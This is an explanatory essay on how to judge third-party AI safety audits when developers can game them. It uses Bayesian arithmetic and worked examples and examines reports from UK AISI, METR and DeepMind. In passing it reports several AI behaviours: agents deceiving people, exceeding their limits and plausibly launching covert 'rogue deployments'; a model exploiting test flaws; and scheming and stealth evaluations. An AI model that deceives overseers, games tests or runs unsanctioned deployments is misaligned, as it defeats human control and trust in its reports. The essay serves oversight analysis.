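*g* = [*s* × *r*/(1 − *r*) × (1 − *p*)/*p* − *m*] / (1 − *m*).

The table keeps the example's audit (*s* = 0.9 and *m* = 0.2) and varies the other two numbers.

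| Risk before the audit | Limit of 3% | Limit of 5% | Limit of 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 21% | 54% | No audit needed |
| 10% | 6% | 28% | 63% |
| 15% | None | 9% | 30% |
| 20% | None | None | 14% |

"None" means that even an honest pass would leave too much risk.

The acceptable risk of releasing an unsafe system depends on the stakes. If releasing a safe system brings one unit of benefit and releasing an unsafe one does 19 units of harm, the decision maker breaks even when the system has a 5% chance of being unsafe. If the harm is about 32 units, the acceptable risk falls to 3% and the tolerable gaming falls from 28% to 6%. A company could therefore reasonably rely on a report when choosing a system to draft newsletters but reject the same report when choosing one to run a chemical plant.

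A decision maker can tolerate more gaming when the audit is more accurate. If an honest audit caught 95% of unsafe systems instead of 80%, the decision maker could tolerate gaming that changed as many as 40% of those failures to passes.

Small weaknesses can also add up. In the original example, a pass supports release only if an unsafe system's total chance of passing is below about 43%. If limited access raises the share of unsafe systems that the auditor misses from 20% to 30%, the risk after a pass is 3.6%. If gaming instead turns 20% of failures into passes, the risk is 4.3%. Either would be acceptable alone, but together they raise the risk to 5.2%, which is too high to support release.

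### When bad news deserves more weight

A developer that designs its own test can remove most of the value of a pass without falsifying anything. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant but must report the outcome truthfully. The judge starts with a 30% belief in guilt and convicts at 50% or more. The investigation that wins the most convictions always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and three times in seven when the defendant is innocent. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

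Developers with the same control over an audit would choose one that every safe system and 47% of unsafe systems pass. Of the 1,000 systems, 947 would pass, and the decision maker would release them all because their 5% risk would be just low enough. The 53 that failed would all be unsafe. On average, the decision maker would gain nothing from the audit, because the harm from the 47 unsafe systems released would cancel out the benefit of the 900 safe ones.

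Real developers have less control, but many can dispute a bad result before publication. Suppose makers of safe systems get 80% of their failures overturned, because they can show that the auditor made a mistake, and makers of unsafe systems get 50% overturned. The remaining failures are 40 unsafe systems and 18 safe ones, so a failure becomes stronger evidence of danger, with the risk rising from 47% to 69%. A pass becomes less reassuring, because the risk after a pass also rises, from 2.4% to 6.4%.

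Shaping does not always make a failed audit stronger evidence that a system is unsafe. When only the makers of unsafe systems can get results overturned, the risk after a failed audit falls to 31%. That is still far above the limit, so the decision stays the same.

The asymmetry can disappear when a developer benefits from alarming results. A claim that a model is dangerously good at hacking also implies that it is a very capable product. Suppose 10% of new models are that dangerous. If 90% of their developers announce it, and only 5% of other developers make the same claim, an announcement raises the probability that a model is that dangerous from 10% to 67%. If 60% of the other developers make the claim because it attracts customers, the probability rises only to 14%.

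This problem arose in April 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company said was too powerful for general release. The AI researcher Yann LeCun called the reaction "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*. Governments wanted independent verification.

In UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed the attack, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model could break into well-defended systems. The result is enough for an organisation to decide whether to fix weak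 security, but not to determine whether a well-protected bank is at risk.

Cheating can also exaggerate a model's abilities. METR estimated how long a task GPT-5.4 could complete, measured by the time a person would need. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the estimate fell from about 13 hours to about six when METR excluded successes in which the model had exploited flaws in the test.

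Reviewers can also be biased towards bad news. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. They set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, to counter the developer's bias towards finding it safe. Reviewers with that aim will find gaps in almost any safety argument, so a long list of gaps from them is weak evidence of danger.

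A specific fault that readers can check gives them stronger grounds to doubt a report. For example, DeepMind assumed in its argument that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues pointed out that in 2024 a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything.

### When a second audit adds little

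If two audits make independent errors, only four of the 100 unsafe systems would pass both, along with 729 of the 900 safe ones, so the risk that a system that passed is unsafe would fall from 2.4% to about 0.5%. If both auditors rely on the same company-supplied data and make the same errors, the risk stays at 2.4%. If the second audit repeats the first one's result half of the time and is independent otherwise, the risk is 1.5%.

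Gaming that affects every audit is worse than an error that every audit shares. Suppose the makers of half the unsafe systems can doctor the data that every auditor uses, so their systems always pass. After one audit, the risk that a passing system is unsafe is 6.9%. A second audit with independent honest errors lowers it only to 6.7%, because the 50 systems with doctored data pass again. Requiring a third pass raises the risk to 7.1%, because honest errors eliminate more safe systems while those 50 remain.

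*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) studies a more realistic combination, in which one line of evidence comes from running the software many times without a failure and the other from a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification. The tests are misleading if the method for recognising failures is wrong, and the proof if the specification is wrong. These doubts are linked because testers may use the same faulty specification to decide what counts as a failure.

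In one plausible example, adding the proof cut the remaining doubt to a third. In other cases, a fully successful second line of evidence reduced confidence. This could happen if, for instance, a faulty specification were easier to satisfy than a correct one. A successful proof would then be evidence that the specification was faulty, which would cast doubt on the tests too. Littlewood and Wright take no position on how often this happens when experts judge real systems.

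Barrett and colleagues found that the tests of stealth in DeepMind's evidence were less independent than their number suggested. They declined to publish likelihood ratios, partly because the pieces of evidence overlapped. Before counting a second report as extra evidence, a decision maker should ask which data, test questions and software the two auditors shared.

### Five questions to put to a report

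The risk after a pass is 2.4% if all the answers are good. The table shows how a bad answer to any one question changes that risk.

| Question | Example of a bad answer | Risk after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | The developer, who picked one that misses 80% of unsafe systems | 9.0% |
| What did the developer refuse to show? | Records whose absence raises the starting risk from 10% to 15% | 3.8% |
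| What did anyone test but not report? | A second independent audit, which the system failed | 16.5% |
| Is the audited version the one in use? | No, and there is a 40% chance that the update made the audit irrelevant | 5.4% |
| What result would have caused a fail? | None | 10.0% |

Published guidance covers these questions unevenly. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to draw up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist for reporting tests of whether models could help make chemical or biological weapons. It covers technical details well but has no item on who selected the evaluator or what the developer withheld from the evaluator. OpenAI's list of what a report should contain also omits both.

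*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer and any conflicts of interest. Readers can learn from these disclosures what reasons an auditor had to be lenient, but not whether the developer rejected a stricter auditor.

A refusal matters even when the resulting risk is acceptable. In the table's example, the 3.8% risk is below the limit, but the share of failures that gaming could turn into passes before the risk exceeds the limit has fallen from 28% to 9%. ISED accepts that evaluators should withhold some details from the public, such as methods for bypassing safeguards and questions that developers could use in training. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details to an independent third party and publishing its statement about them. Readers can then tell which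 details an independent body has checked and which nobody outside the company has seen.

To reveal unreported tests, a report should state how many times the evaluator ran each test and give the average result as well as the best. McCaslin and colleagues include both on their checklist, along with any notable disagreement about what the results mean. If a report needs the company's permission to be published and never appears, outsiders cannot tell whether the company blocked it. Anthropic has waived its right to block METR's reports, but some evaluators with narrower access, including SecureBio, still need its permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

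The tested version can go out of date quickly. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, UK AISI's second simulated network. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that by mid-May a newer version had completed it in three of ten attempts and the first network in six of ten. A buyer who relied on the April failure would have underestimated the newer version.

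Test results depend on the settings and the effort allowed, as well as on the version of the model tested. OpenAI notes that increasing the computing budget tenfold improved results by up to 59% in one set of UK AISI's hacking tests, and that results were still improving at the highest budget. A low score on a small budget is therefore weak evidence that a model is incapable.

Evaluators should decide what counts as a failure before they see any results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* advises them to fix their objective first and to document each change to the procedure, including why they made it and how it affected the results. McCaslin and colleagues also want reports to state which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and whether the evaluator registered those conditions in advance.

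The claim needs to be as precise as the threshold. Barrett and colleagues judged that DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not show expert-level stealth on the tested tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the stealth to cause harm in real use. A decision maker concerned with real use should therefore treat the results as weak support.

### Reading METR's Frontier Risk Report

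METR's *Frontier Risk Report* mainly examined whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026 could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains this limit: agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

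The five questions reveal both strengths and weaknesses:

- The companies took part voluntarily and could leave without any public notice until they approved the use of their non-public information. Readers therefore cannot infer anything from a company's absence.
- METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, nothing the companies had removed was important to its conclusions. That assurance cannot cover anything the companies never showed METR.
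- METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.
- The report covers the models of early 2026, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.
- An agent that showed the skill to hide from a determined investigation would have contradicted the reassuring conclusion. Words such as "plausibly" and "highly robust" still leave room for judgment.

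These answers affect each conclusion differently.

| Conclusion | Main evidence | Decision it can support in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment | METR's tests, known incidents and company information | Requiring companies to monitor the agents they use internally |
| On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits | Public and private incidents, and cheating in METR's own tests | Requiring checks on agents' work |
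| Agents could not make a rogue deployment highly robust | Weak stealth and strategic judgment in the models of early 2026 | None about newer models |
| Monitoring the models' written reasoning was likely to work | Technical evidence, plus companies' statements about training | Relying on such monitoring, if someone first confirms that the evidence holds for the current model |

A decision maker can still use the two unfavourable conclusions because the companies had opportunities to weaken them and newer models are more capable. METR also sent the companies a draft a week before publication, giving them a chance to point out factual errors, and made minor corrections. The companies had no right to approve the report itself.

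In the spring, a company board, for example, could have used the reassuring conclusion about robustness to decide whether to keep using the agents it already had. A regulator should not use it to approve a model released in December. The conclusion about monitoring depends partly on the companies' word that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. An assessor with access to training records could check that claim.

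The report cannot help an insurer decide which of the four companies should pay the lowest premium, because METR was reluctant to compare them. That reluctance may, however, have kept the companies willing to take part.

### What if nobody knows how much gaming there is?

A decision maker can often apply the 28% threshold with only a bound on how many failures gaming has hidden. In most audits of advanced AI, nobody can measure the actual number. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that uncertainty about safety claims is inevitable and that expert judgment will continue to play an important part.

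Suppose a decision maker is 90% sure that gaming turns at most 10% of failures into passes, and gives the remaining 10% probability to the worst case, in which it turns all of them into passes. An unsafe system then has a 35% chance of passing, and the risk that a system that passed is unsafe is 4.2%. If the decision maker is only 75% sure, that risk is 5.4%. They need to be about 80% sure to release the system, which is much easier to judge than the exact rate. If they have no basis for being that sure, they should not rely on the pass.

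Sometimes both ends of a range lead to the same decision. If a company requires extra safeguards for any model that can complete four-hour tasks, METR's estimates of six and 13 hours for GPT-5.4 both trigger them. If the threshold is eight hours, the company has to find out which successes were genuine.

A decision maker can replace some of the guesswork with backchecks, in which a second body repeats a random sample of the audit's checks. If it repeats 59 checks from a large audit and finds no false results, the decision maker can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the audit's results are false. This works for results within a report but not across companies, because there are too few advanced AI developers to sample 59 of them. A backcheck also cannot reveal that a developer trained its model for the test.

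A decision maker can also tolerate more gaming if they can reverse the decision. Suppose a gradual, closely monitored release would let them withdraw an unsafe system early enough to cut the harm from 19 times the benefit of a safe release to 11.5 times that benefit. The acceptable risk would rise from 5% to 8%, and the tolerable gaming from 28% to 63%. This works only if the benefit stays about the same and the monitoring detects the problem in time.

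McCaslin and colleagues point out that publishing a model's weights is often irreversible, because anyone can keep a copy. A decision maker considering an irreversible release has to use the stricter limit from the start.
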